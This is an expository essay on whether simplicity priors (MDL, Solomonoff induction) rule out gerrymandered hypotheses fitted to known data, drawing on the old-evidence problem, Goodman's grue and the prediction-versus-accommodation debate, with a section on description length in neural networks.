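# Whether simplicity priors screen out gerrymandered fits to known data in learned models

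## Known evidence, description length and learned models

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis less initial probability the longer its description. Statisticians, philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers use such priors to choose between hypotheses that fit the same data. One hope is that these priors will screen out gerrymandered fits, which are hypotheses that match the evidence through case-by-case clauses rather than a regularity. Gerrymandering is most worrying for known evidence, the data available when someone forms a hypothesis or trains a model, because anyone who has the data can write a hypothesis to fit them.

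In a hypothetical example, an exact rule for a record of 1,000 yes/no outcomes takes 60 bits to state, about as much as eight characters of plain text. Three other descriptions fit the record equally well. The first is a lookup table that lists every outcome. The second is a shorter, wrong rule of 40 bits that fails on 20 of the outcomes, with those 20 listed as exceptions. The third is the right rule with an extra clause that reverses every answer after item 1,000.

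| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Errors on the 1,000 known items | Answer for item 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 60 | 0 | Right |
| Right rule, reversed after item 1,000 | about 90 | 0 | Wrong |
| Wrong rule with 20 exceptions | about 240 | 0 | Right about 49 times in 50, if the rule keeps failing at the same rate |
| Lookup table | about 1,000 | 0 | None |

Ten yes/no answers, or 10 bits, can identify one item among 1,024, so listing 20 exceptions takes about 200 bits. (A code that ignores the order of the list needs only 138 bits, but the ranking stays the same.) The reversal clause has to state where the reversal begins. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes a code that uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for a whole number k, or 21 bits for 1,000. Nine more bits is a fair guess for the instruction to reverse.

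### Probabilities and code lengths

Bayesian reasoning works with three quantities. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in, the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

All four hypotheses in the table give the known record a likelihood of 1, so the record cannot change the odds between them. Any preference in the posterior comes from the prior, which means it matters a great deal where the prior comes from. The old-evidence problem is the question of what "before the data" can mean for a hypothesis that someone wrote with the data in hand.

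Simplicity priors derive their probabilities from codes. A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, and no codeword may begin another, so that the reader knows where each message ends. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the chance that the first L tosses spell out a particular codeword of L bits is 2^-L. Since no codeword begins another, at most one can appear at the start of the sequence. The chances for all the codewords therefore add up to 1 or less, and a description of L bits can be assigned a probability of 2^-L. Conversely, for any probability distribution P there is a code that uses −log₂ P(z) bits for message z, up to rounding. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial.

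In the example, the reversed rule is 30 bits longer than the right rule, so its prior is smaller by a factor of 2^30, about a billion. The patched rule's prior is smaller by a factor of 2^180.

All of this depends on fixing the code before seeing the data. As Grünwald notes, once a sequence is known, one can always design a code that gives it the codeword "1", which moves the gerrymandering from the hypothesis into the code. When the code is fixed in advance, short descriptions are rare, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this counting argument to show that a string of n fair coin tosses has a chance below 2^-c of having a program at least c bits shorter than itself. For 1,000 tosses and a 60-bit program, that chance is below 2^-940, so random data would almost never have a rule as short as the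 one in the example.

Few real hypotheses fit everything, and the two-part code extends the accounting to those that do not. It adds the bits that state the hypothesis to the bits that state the data once the hypothesis is given:

L(H) + L(D|H)

The second part only has to cover what the hypothesis gets wrong. Minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, tells the investigator to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total:

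H* = the H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H)

Later versions of MDL replace the two-part code with other codes that serve the same purpose. Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points, but its many coefficients make L(H) large, and it usually predicts further points from the same source badly. A straight line makes L(H) small but leaves large errors. The total description length tends to be smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

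In the running example, the 20 exceptions can go in either part of the description. If the hypothesis includes them, L(H) is 240 bits and L(D|H) is zero. If the hypothesis is just the 40-bit rule, the exceptions add the same 200 bits to L(D|H) instead. The wrong rule can also be treated as a probabilistic hypothesis that gives its own answer a 98% chance each time. Each of the 980 successes then takes about 0.03 bits and each of the 20 failures takes 5.6 bits, for a total of 141 bits. In each case, the exceptions add far more than the 20 bits that the wrong rule saves by being shorter.

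The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes a chosen universal machine U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, though that constant can matter for short data. A more serious limit is that no program computes K for every string. In practice, MDL therefore uses narrower codes, and Grünwald acknowledges that some regular sequences will look irregular as a result.

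Ray Solomonoff built a theory of induction on the same idea in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace its ingredients to two old maxims that pull in opposite directions: Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Occam advised discarding all but the simplest. The Solomonoff prior keeps every computable hypothesis and shrinks its weight with its complexity:

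w(H) = 2^-K(H)

Suppose the universal machine runs random coin tosses as its program. Its output has some chance of beginning with the data observed so far, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that this chance agrees, up to a constant factor, with the average of all hypotheses under the prior. He also shows that if a fixed rule of prior weight w generates the sequence, the probability that the resulting predictor does not assign to the true outcomes, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most ln(1/w). For a 60-bit rule, this limits the total to about 42, so the predictor may be badly wrong early on but not indefinitely.

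The guarantee applies to the running total and gives little assurance about any single item, such as the 1,001st. Hutter points out that, oddly, the weight on "the pattern breaks after item n" depends on how short a description n has, so the predictor gives more weight to a break at n = 2^20 than at a comparable n with no short description. Likewise, the reversed rule has a slightly shorter description if the reversal comes at a round number like 1,000 than if it comes at an unremarkable one.

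### What a learned model is

So far, a hypothesis has been something a person could write down. A neural network instead consists of an architecture, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, the numbers those operations combine with an input to produce an output. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the outputs match the training data.

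Language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and their standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. By the correspondence above, this loss is a code length. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes how, in practice, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns a model's probabilities into a code for each output whose length is within 2 bits of the loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that current training already optimizes for maximum compression.

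But this compression covers only the second part of the code. Recovering the data requires the model as well as the coded text, so the bits for the model's parameters should strictly be counted too, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges. Training on the loss alone minimises L(D|H) and includes no explicit term for L(H). Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that the usual remedies do not supply this term. Penalties on large weights, or on the number of weights in use, do not limit the precision of each weight, so a network could in principle encode an entire body of training text as a string of digits in one weight.

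*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines a two-part code for a network using the set of possible weight settings, the architecture that maps each setting to a function, and a prior over the settings. The first part of the code is the negative logarithm of the prior for the chosen weights, and the second part is the loss. Whoever sets up the code chooses the prior separately from the architecture, and that choice determines what counts as simple. Writing out every weight in full is an obvious but poor choice. Finzi and colleagues warn that it can greatly overstate how much information the weights hold, especially when the model is large and there is little data. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to store, even if it computes only the 60-bit rule.

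Looking inside the network for the rule does not settle the matter either. Each clause of a written hypothesis has a place on the page, but a network computes each answer from a great many weights, and any one weight contributes to the answers for many inputs. Different weights can also give the same function. For example, swapping two internal units along with all their connections changes every number in those places but no output. So no part of the weights can be read as "the hypothesis" or as "the fact that item 17 is a yes". Shaw and colleagues constructed an exception on paper, using a compiler to lay out a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, so that one block of its weights holds a program and the rest act as an interpreter that runs it. Ordinary training does not enforce such a layout.

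Suppose a network trained on the 1,000 outcomes reaches a loss of almost zero. It may compute the right rule, compute the wrong rule and correct it in 20 places, or store something close to the table. The loss is the same in each case. The network is a compressed model if a description of it plus the leftover bits comes to less than the 1,000 bits of the record. If it matches the record without that saving, it is merely fitted. To tell which it is, we have to measure the description or test the network on new items.

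### Arbitrary facts and lawful ones

Whether a large lookup table inside a network is proof of gerrymandering depends on the facts in it, because some facts follow no rule.

Birthdays are the standard example of arbitrary facts, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines as answers drawn uniformly at random and independently for each question. With 365 possible dates, specifying one birthday takes about 8.5 bits and specifying 1,000 takes about 8,500, because knowing 999 of them does not shorten the description of the last. The paper reports asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

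They also derive a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. This is because the share of facts that appear once estimates how much is missing from the data, and the model has no basis for inferring a missing birthday.

Lawful facts are those that a rule generates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as arithmetic, and finds no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to errors on the systematic ones. One procedure for addition covers every sum, including sums that nobody has written down. Storing a million sums separately therefore takes a much longer description than storing a short program that generates them.

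That is why storing birthdays is not gerrymandering. The list is already the shortest description, and any system that answers correctly must hold those 8.5 bits per person somewhere. Calling half the list a rule and the other half exceptions would not make it shorter. A stored fact is one that a network can reproduce because its weights encode that item. It counts as part of a gerrymandered fit only when the network lists cases in place of an available regularity. The 20 exceptions in the running example do count, because the right rule covers them at no extra length.

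Many data sets are partly lawful and partly arbitrary. Grünwald considers a random-looking sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. A code that uses this proportion can compress the sequence to roughly 7,200 bits, but what remains is arbitrary.

Errors are also an unreliable guide. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct count is not arbitrary. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter before answering and counts correctly, so Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor model of a subject that follows rules.

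Data can also follow a rule that a learner cannot feasibly find. Pseudorandom generators are short programs that stretch a small secret seed into a long output, and on standard cryptographic assumptions no feasible computation can tell that output from coin tosses. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the program and seed are short. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a learner with limited computing power, almost all of it counts as random content, with next to no structure to learn. Such a learner has to store the output item by item, as it would store birthdays. It would be odd to call the resulting fit gerrymandered, since nobody without the seed could feasibly find the rule.

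## How a simplicity prior treats fits to known evidence

In the running example, a short rule and three rivals fit the 1,000 outcomes equally well, so the choice among them depends on the prior. But whoever writes the hypotheses already knows these outcomes, and on a standard Bayesian account, evidence that is already known cannot support any hypothesis.

### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. Scientists often argue for new theories from old facts, and his best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, its closest point to the sun, shifts over time in a way that Newton's theory of gravity did not explain. Astronomers had known this for half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift. Physicists have counted this explanation as strong support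 for relativity ever since.

Bayesians usually say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). By 1915 the shift was already certain, so P(E) = 1. Something certain stays certain on the supposition that H is true, so P(E|H) = 1 as well. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

and the shift does nothing for relativity. By the same argument, the 1,000 known outcomes do nothing for the 60-bit rule.

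Allowing a little doubt about E lets it support H only slightly. If E is 99% certain, becoming fully certain of it can raise the probability of H by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or about 1%. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, makes a similar calculation and objects that such a tiny effect doesn't account for the strong support the perihelion gave relativity.

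Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two questions. The historical question is how Einstein's confidence in general relativity could rise in 1915 when he considered the shift in Mercury's perihelion, which he already knew about. The ahistorical question is in what sense that shift still supports the theory today, when it no longer changes anyone's confidence.

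One reply uses counterfactual probabilities: E confirms H if learning E would have raised the probability of H for someone who did not already know E. Garber accepts some version of this for the ahistorical question, though he asks what P(E) and all the other probabilities would then have been. Pregel notes that the answer is easy to calculate for rolls of a die, but it is not easy for Mercury's orbit, because people ran experiments and formed beliefs that they would not have formed without E. Going back to 1859, when Urbain Le Verrier recognised the anomaly, would give a state of belief very different from Einstein's in 1915.

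For the historical question, Garber proposes that Einstein learned that H entails E, rather than E itself. Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it cannot represent this discovery. Garber instead treats "H entails E" as a statement a reasoner can be unsure of, and he proves that learning it can raise the probability of H even though P(E) = 1.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, finds it bizarre to treat the discovery that general relativity entails Mercury's perihelion shift as evidence for the theory. The entailment is a matter of pure mathematics, so an arithmetical truth would end up confirming a theory of gravity. He also points out that physicists, including Einstein, took the shift itself to be the evidence. Discovering the entailment did make them more confident, but a drug might have done that too without being evidence for the theory.

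Howson prefers to work with odds:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The two likelihoods depend on what each theory implies about E, not on whether anyone already knows E. The perihelion shift was likely if relativity was true and very unlikely under the only rival theory, so the ratio is large. Howson credits the point to Rosenkrantz, whose *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* also argues that simpler theories can gain more support from evidence. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, call the claim that Bayesian analysis gives old evidence no weight "simply incorrect".

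If the odds before E are only someone's personal opinion, that person can still favour a hypothesis cooked up to fit the data. Glymour's *Why I am not a Bayesian* (1996), a reprint of the chapter that contains the old-evidence argument, also argues that personal probabilities cannot explain why scientists look down on ad hoc theories. Howson wants the prior odds to reflect simplicity and freedom from ad hoc features, but he doubts that anyone could reduce these qualities to a single number.

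### Hutter's claim

In his discussion of old evidence, Hutter says that the Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis H the same probability whether or not anyone knows the evidence E. The prior also covers hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet, so a new hypothesis doesn't need a new prior. He concludes that "cheats are automatically penalized" because hypotheses built to fit E will be complex, with K(H) at least as large as K(E) up to a constant, while a theory "from scratch" has a K(H) of some small constant size.

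This answers the ahistorical question well. The P(E) in Bayes' rule is now the average probability that all the hypotheses give to E, weighted by their priors, rather than anyone's present certainty. In the running example, if no other short program produces the record, that average is about 2^-60, and nearly all of it comes from the right rule. The record therefore raises the right rule's probability from 2^-60 to nearly 1. This is the counterfactual reply with Garber's missing numbers supplied, at least in principle, since K is not computable.

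The historical question has no such answer here. Garber observes that a reasoner who knows all logical truths sees immediately which known observations a new hypothesis entails, and so can never discover an entailment later. Hutter's predictor is an ideal reasoner of this kind. Its average includes all the hypotheses and their consequences from the beginning, so unlike Einstein in 1915, it has no entailments left to discover.

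Pregel doubts that an ideal so far from real science can be the only standard of rationality. Copernicus showed that a sun-centred system explains well-known observations such as the apparent backward motion of the planets, but Aristarchus had proposed such a system eighteen centuries earlier. Still, the ahistorical question matters more for screening out gerrymandered fits, because it concerns which hypotheses deserve belief given the evidence rather than how anyone came to be confident in them.

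Hutter's remark about cheats needs qualifying. Garber thought that E should add nothing to the credibility of a hypothesis constructed specifically to account for it. Under the universal prior, E raises the probability of such a hypothesis by the same factor as any other that predicts E with certainty, so the screening comes entirely from the hypotheses' prior probabilities. The record multiplies the probabilities of the right rule and the lookup table alike by about 2^60, which raises the lookup table's from 2^-1000 to 2^-940.

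The inequality between K(H) and K(E) also rules out short fitted hypotheses only when E is complex. Any hypothesis that fully determines the record can serve as a program for printing it, so the record's shortest description cannot be much longer than the hypothesis. This holds for every such hypothesis, including the right rule. In the example, the right rule generates the record, so K(E) is not much more than 60 bits, and the inequality doesn't force a fitted hypothesis to be longer than that.

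The prior penalizes a rule for its length, regardless of how someone arrived at it. The 60-bit rule gets the same prior whether someone found it by studying the record or guessed it in advance. (Whether the person who guessed it deserves more credit is the old dispute over accommodation and prediction.) If someone sees that the record stops at item 1,000 and adds a reversal at exactly that point, this lowers the rule's prior only by the amount due to the extra clause's length.

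### The penalty in bits

The size of each rival's penalty depends on how it departs from the rule. The lookup table takes 1,000 bits and the rule takes 60, so the table's penalty is 940 bits, which makes its odds against the rule about 1 to 10^283.

The wrong rule takes 40 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 (or 2^138) ways to choose 20 items from 1,000, so a code that ignores order takes 138 bits to list the rule's 20 exceptions. The total is 178 bits, which is 118 more than the competing rule takes.

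The position in the reversal clause also has a cheaper code. Hutter gives an upper bound on the complexity of a whole number n, up to a constant:

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n

For n = 1,000 this comes to 10.0 + 6.6, or about 17 bits, compared with the 21 bits for the position in Grünwald's simpler code. Allowing only 5 bits for the instruction to reverse, also fewer than before, helps the rival too. Its description is then about 22 bits longer than the rule's, and its odds against the rule are about 1 in 3 million.

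The gaps widen at very different rates as the record grows. The table below shows how many more bits each rival needs than the right rule, assuming the wrong rule fails on 2% of items throughout and the reversal always begins just after the last known item.

| Rival | 100 known items | 1,000 known items | 1,000,000 known items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 40 | 940 | about 1,000,000 |
| Wrong rule with exceptions | −8 | 118 | about 141,000 |
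| Right rule, reversed after the last known item | 17 | 22 | 34 |

Against enumeration, the penalty is very strong. The table needs one more bit for every new item, and the rule needs none.

A simplicity prior penalises a patched rule in proportion to the patching, so a rule that needs few patches can still win. With only 100 known items, the wrong rule has failed about twice. Listing two exceptions among 100 items takes about 12 bits, which is less than the 20 bits that the wrong rule saves by being shorter. The prior therefore favours the gerrymandered fit, with odds of about 200 to 1. The right rule takes the lead only somewhere past 150 items. Even with 1,000 items, a 40-bit rule with a single exception would take about 50 bits and beat the right rule. The prior favours the right rule only once there is enough data to produce exceptions that take more bits to list than the shorter rule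 saves.

The reversal clause is different because its description barely grows with more data. Going from a thousand items to a million adds only 12 bits. The rival needs no extra bits for items that the rule fails to cover, so only the number giving the position gets longer.

There is also more than one possible reversal. The record rules out those that begin before item 1,000 (the outcomes would already show them), but it is compatible with a reversal after item 1,000, after item 1,001, and so on forever. Each has its own share of the prior. A position code of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits corresponds to a weight of 1/(n (log₂ n)²), and the 5-bit instruction multiplies this by 1/32. The combined weight of all the later reversals, relative to the right rule, is therefore

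(1/32) × Σ 1/(n (log₂ n)²), for n = 1,000, 1,001, 1,002, ...

An integral gives a close approximation to the sum:

(1/32) × (ln 2)² / ln 1,000 ≈ (1/32) × 0.070 ≈ 1/460

One reversal has odds of about 1 in 3 million, but all of them together have odds of about 1 in 460. With a million known items, a thousand times as many, the combined odds would only halve, to about 1 in 920.

Most of this weight belongs to reversals that begin many items later. Reversals that begin within the next 1,000 items account for about 1 in 5,000, and roughly half of the total belongs to reversals more than a million items away. It is therefore safe to rely on the right rule to predict item 1,001, but less safe to assume that it holds for all future items.

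Adding up the rivals' weights does little to improve the odds of the other two kinds. There are about a trillion (2^40) descriptions of 40 bits. If every one were a wrong rule with only 20 failures, their combined odds against the right rule would still be 2^-78, or about 1 in 3 × 10^23. Many lookup tables agree on the known items and differ in what they add afterwards, but their combined weight is no more than that of the bare table, however many continuations there are.

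The figure of 1 in 460 covers only reversals. A rival could also follow the rule up to some item and then switch to answering "yes" every time, or to any other behaviour. Since the weights of all possible instructions add up to at most 1, the total for rivals of this form is at most 32 times larger, or about 1 in 14.

These odds of later departures depend on the code, and none of them come from the data. Grünwald's code uses more bits for large numbers, and with the same 5-bit instruction it lowers the combined odds of all later reversals from 1 in 460 to about 1 in 64,000. Both codes are reasonable, and the 1,000 outcomes give no reason to prefer either. But switching codes would make no practical difference to the lookup table's 940 bits.

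### Goodman's grue

The rule with a late reversal is a version of the "new riddle of induction", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the riddle with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports "all emeralds are green" but fits equally well with the hypothesis that emeralds are green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards.

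Goodman argued that which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language. In English, the second is more complicated because it needs a date. But suppose a language has no words for green or blue and instead has "grue", meaning green before the date and blue afterwards, and "bleen", meaning blue before the date and green afterwards. In that language, "all emeralds are grue" is short and needs no date, while the ordinary hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and bleen afterwards".

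The same swap works in the running example. If the code has a built-in symbol for "the opposite answer after item 1,000", the reversed rule could take 60 bits and the right rule 82. The right rule would then be 22 bits longer than the reversed rule instead of 22 bits shorter, with the record unchanged. A simplicity prior therefore favours green over grue only if green has the shorter description on its reference machine.

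Computer scientists and physicists have tried several ways to resolve Goodman's grue paradox. *Ideas Behind Kolmogorov Complexity and Related Kolmogorov's Ideas about The Physical Impossibility* considers theories that match normal physics until some year Y and then predict something else. Testing such a theory requires experiments up to year Y, so a later break requires more experiments. The paper also reports the physicist's natural reaction that green is a natural property and grue is an abnormal one. Goodman knew of this reply but did not consider the paradox solved, because nobody had formalized the reply consistently.

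*Law without law* (2017) addresses the riddle in a theory built on algorithmic probability. According to one of its theorems, a yes/no test that a computer can carry out on an observer's data will very probably keep giving the answer "yes" if it has done so for long enough. But for any such test f, one can define a second test, f′, that agrees with f until the data reach some enormous length N and gives the opposite answer after that. If both tests have always given "yes" up to length N, they cannot both continue to do so. The paper resolves the conflict by noting that the theorem is asymptotic, so it applies only once the record is long enough. This removes the contradiction, but an observer who has not reached N still cannot tell whether the record is long enough.

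Two years after Hutter's paper, his *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the grue problem and the question "What is the prior of H?" as open. Hutter expected Solomonoff's theory to overcome them but said the effort might "discover some catch" in the theory. New proposals continue to appear, such as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025).

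### What the error bound guarantees

Even if the prior cannot exclude late departures, the bound on the predictor's total error limits their effect. The earlier form of that bound covered only sequences that follow a fixed rule, but Hutter also gives a more general form.

Suppose that a computable process μ generates the data, possibly with some randomness. Before each item, the universal predictor gives a probability ξ(a) to each possible outcome a, while the true probability is μ(a). Hutter measures the error at item t by the squared Hellinger distance:

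h_t = Σ (√ξ(a) − √μ(a))², summed over the outcomes a

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and 2 when they have no outcome in common. The theorem says that the expected errors, added up over an infinite sequence, satisfy

Σ E[h_t] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The predictor averages over all hypotheses, and the true one, μ, has weight 2^-K(μ). The predictor's probability for the whole sequence is therefore never less than 2^-K(μ) times the true probability. This means that encoding the sequence with the predictor takes at most K(μ) more bits than encoding it with the true hypothesis, and every bad prediction counts toward that limit.

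When the outcomes follow a fixed rule with no randomness, the predictor adds at least one bit to its total loss each time it gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less. If the rule is 60 bits long, the total loss is at most 60 bits, so this can happen at most 60 times, however long the sequence runs.

The bound limits only the total error, so the errors can fall at the worst possible moment. Suppose the reversed rule is true. It takes 82 bits, so the limit on total error rises from about 42 to about 57. Over the first 1,000 items, the predictor cannot distinguish the two rules and comes to favour the ordinary one overwhelmingly. At item 1,001 it gives the true outcome a probability of roughly 1 in 3 million. The log loss on that one prediction is about 22 bits, which is the whole difference in length between the two rules. The theorem still holds in this case, so it is compatible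 with near-certainty in the wrong answer on the first item outside the known record.

Hutter acknowledges this gap and tries to narrow it. For deterministic sequences in general, he derives a limit of 2^(2Km − K(n)), up to a constant factor, on the probability of a wrong answer at item n itself. Here Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the sequence so far. With 60 bits for Km and 17 for K(n), the limit is 2^103. Since no probability exceeds 1, the limit gives no information about a rule as long as the one in the example.

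A second result limits the errors still to come after n items:

Σ E[h_t] for t > n ≤ (K(μ | data so far) + K(n)) ln 2, up to a constant

The first term is the complexity of the true process for someone who already has the data. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats one picture with a complexity of a million bits. The original bound allows on the order of a million errors, but after a single copy the new bound allows only a small constant number, because the data already contain the picture. In the running example, if the record very nearly determines the true rule, the first term is small and the second is about 17 bits. The limit on future error then falls from 42 at the outset to around 12, which still leaves ample room for a confident mistake at item 1,001.

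The guarantees for individual items are much better if the items are independent draws from one unchanging source. Hutter reports that the expected error at item n is then at most K(θ) ln 2 / n, up to a constant factor, where θ is the source's fixed probabilities. If these take 60 bits to describe, the limit at item 1,000 is about 0.04. But an unchanging source cannot start reversing its answers after item 1,000, so the assumption excludes the grue-like rivals before the simplicity prior is applied. Hutter doubts that the assumption holds for many of the standard examples. He notes that ornithologists do not sample ravens independently at random, and that treating sunrises as independent draws is "more than questionable".

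## Whether simplicity can replace the demand for new predictions

Long before anyone defined a simplicity prior, philosophers of science guarded against ad hoc hypotheses by giving a hypothesis more credit for fitting evidence that its author had not used to build it. Predictivism is the view that fitting such evidence (prediction) confirms a hypothesis more strongly than fitting evidence used to build it (accommodation).

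The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes gave a reply closer to the argument from simplicity. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually has some other reason for it, and that this reason adds to the support from the fit. A guess made without such a reason gains nothing from coming before the evidence. If Keynes is right, a prior that captured those other reasons would make it irrelevant whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first.

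### Two readings of novelty

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a prediction as novel if nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory. This makes confirmation depend on the date of an observation, which many philosophers found implausible. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. But his example suggests a slightly different criterion, that the theorist did not use the fact to build the theory. On his account, Einstein constructed general relativity without using the known shift in Mercury's perihelion. Philosophers now call this second criterion use-novelty, and John Worrall developed it further.

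In the running example, suppose someone finds the 60-bit rule by studying only the first 500 outcomes and then checks it against the other 500. All 1,000 outcomes predate the rule, but the last 500 are use-novel because they weren't used to find it.

In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler finds two incompatible versions of use-novelty in Worrall's papers. One depends on whether the theorist actually used the evidence, and the other on whether the theory has a free parameter, an adjustable number, that the evidence could fix. Worrall's frequent example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of each colour. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the wave theory with that wavelength only if the wave theory already has support from elsewhere.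 Once the wavelength is fixed, a successful prediction about a different experiment supports the wave theory itself.

The parameter version does not require anyone to reconstruct the theorist's thinking. It also implies that the 40-bit rule with 20 exceptions gains no support from getting those 20 items right, because the exceptions were taken from the record.

Some philosophers have denied that evidence can ever support a hypothesis built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts used to build a model had no chance of refuting it. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, repeat a simple counterexample. Marsha measures her desk at 150 centimetres wide and concludes that its width is between 149 and 151 centimetres. The measurement supports this hypothesis very well, even though she used it to build the hypothesis.

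### Prediction as a sign of a reliable method

Most predictivists now defend the weaker claim that prediction matters because it is a sign of some other good feature of a hypothesis. If so, anyone who could check for that feature directly would not need the prediction.

Roger White's 2003 account uses three statements:

- ES: the theorist selected a theory that entails the datum.
- DS: the theorist designed the theory to entail the datum.
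- RA: the theorist's selection was reliably aimed at the truth, meaning roughly that the process behind it had a good chance of reaching a true theory.

If a theory was not designed to fit the data, its fit is evidence that the theorist's method is reliable, because a reliable method would help to explain how the theorist arrived at a theory that fits. If the theory was designed to fit, the design already explains the fit, so the fit is no evidence of reliability. White thinks theories not designed to fit would keep this advantage even for well-informed scientists, since they cannot be fully sure how reliable their own methods are.

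A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes the same point with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another announces all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The second person's prediction for the last toss seems far more credible. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so even someone who thought a reliable prediction method very unlikely should now suspect that the second person has one.

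Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example, making the tosses alternate between tails and heads. The two forecasts then seem about equally credible. Description length explains the difference. In Maher's version, the recited results are a lookup table of 99 bits, which implies nothing about the next toss, while the successful forecaster may have a shorter description that nobody else can see. Everyone can see the short description in Lange's version, so they learn little more from the successful forecast.

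### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory overfits when it matches data containing random error more closely than a good theory would.

They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who obtain the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part, D1, and then accurately predicts the rest, D2. Annie builds hers with all the data in hand. If Penny had fitted the noise in D1, her theory would probably have done badly on D2, where the noise is different. Her success is therefore evidence that she balanced fit against simplicity:

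P(Penny predicts D2 well | she balanced fit and simplicity) > P(Penny predicts D2 well | she overfitted D1)

Annie's close fit to D2 is not evidence of this kind, because overfitting would have produced it too.

Penny's successful predictions matter here only as evidence about her method. If she and Annie propose the same theory, it deserves the same confidence whoever proposed it. If they propose different theories and an evaluator can score both for fit and simplicity, those scores are enough to choose between the theories. Penny's predictions can be a reason to prefer her theory when the evaluator does not know which theories the two proposed or how they built them. A theorist known to balance fit and simplicity therefore needs no new predictions to answer the charge of overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often each situation arises in science.

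Lee objects that one of the two likelihood inequalities central to their argument lacks good support. Even when such an inequality holds, the strength of the evidence depends on how often overfitted theories succeed. Suppose balanced theories predict D2 well 80% of the time. If overfitted theories do so 10% of the time, Penny's success raises the odds that her theory is balanced by a factor of 8. If D2 is so easy to predict that overfitted theories succeed 70% of the time, the factor is only about 1.14.

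### Akaike's criterion

Hitchcock and Sober's approach builds on a 1994 paper by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. In this setting, a model is a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters, such as all straight lines. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) gives each model the score

log L − k

where L is the probability that the model's best-fitting member gives to the data, the logarithm is natural, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, this score is an unbiased estimate of how well the model will predict new data from the same source.

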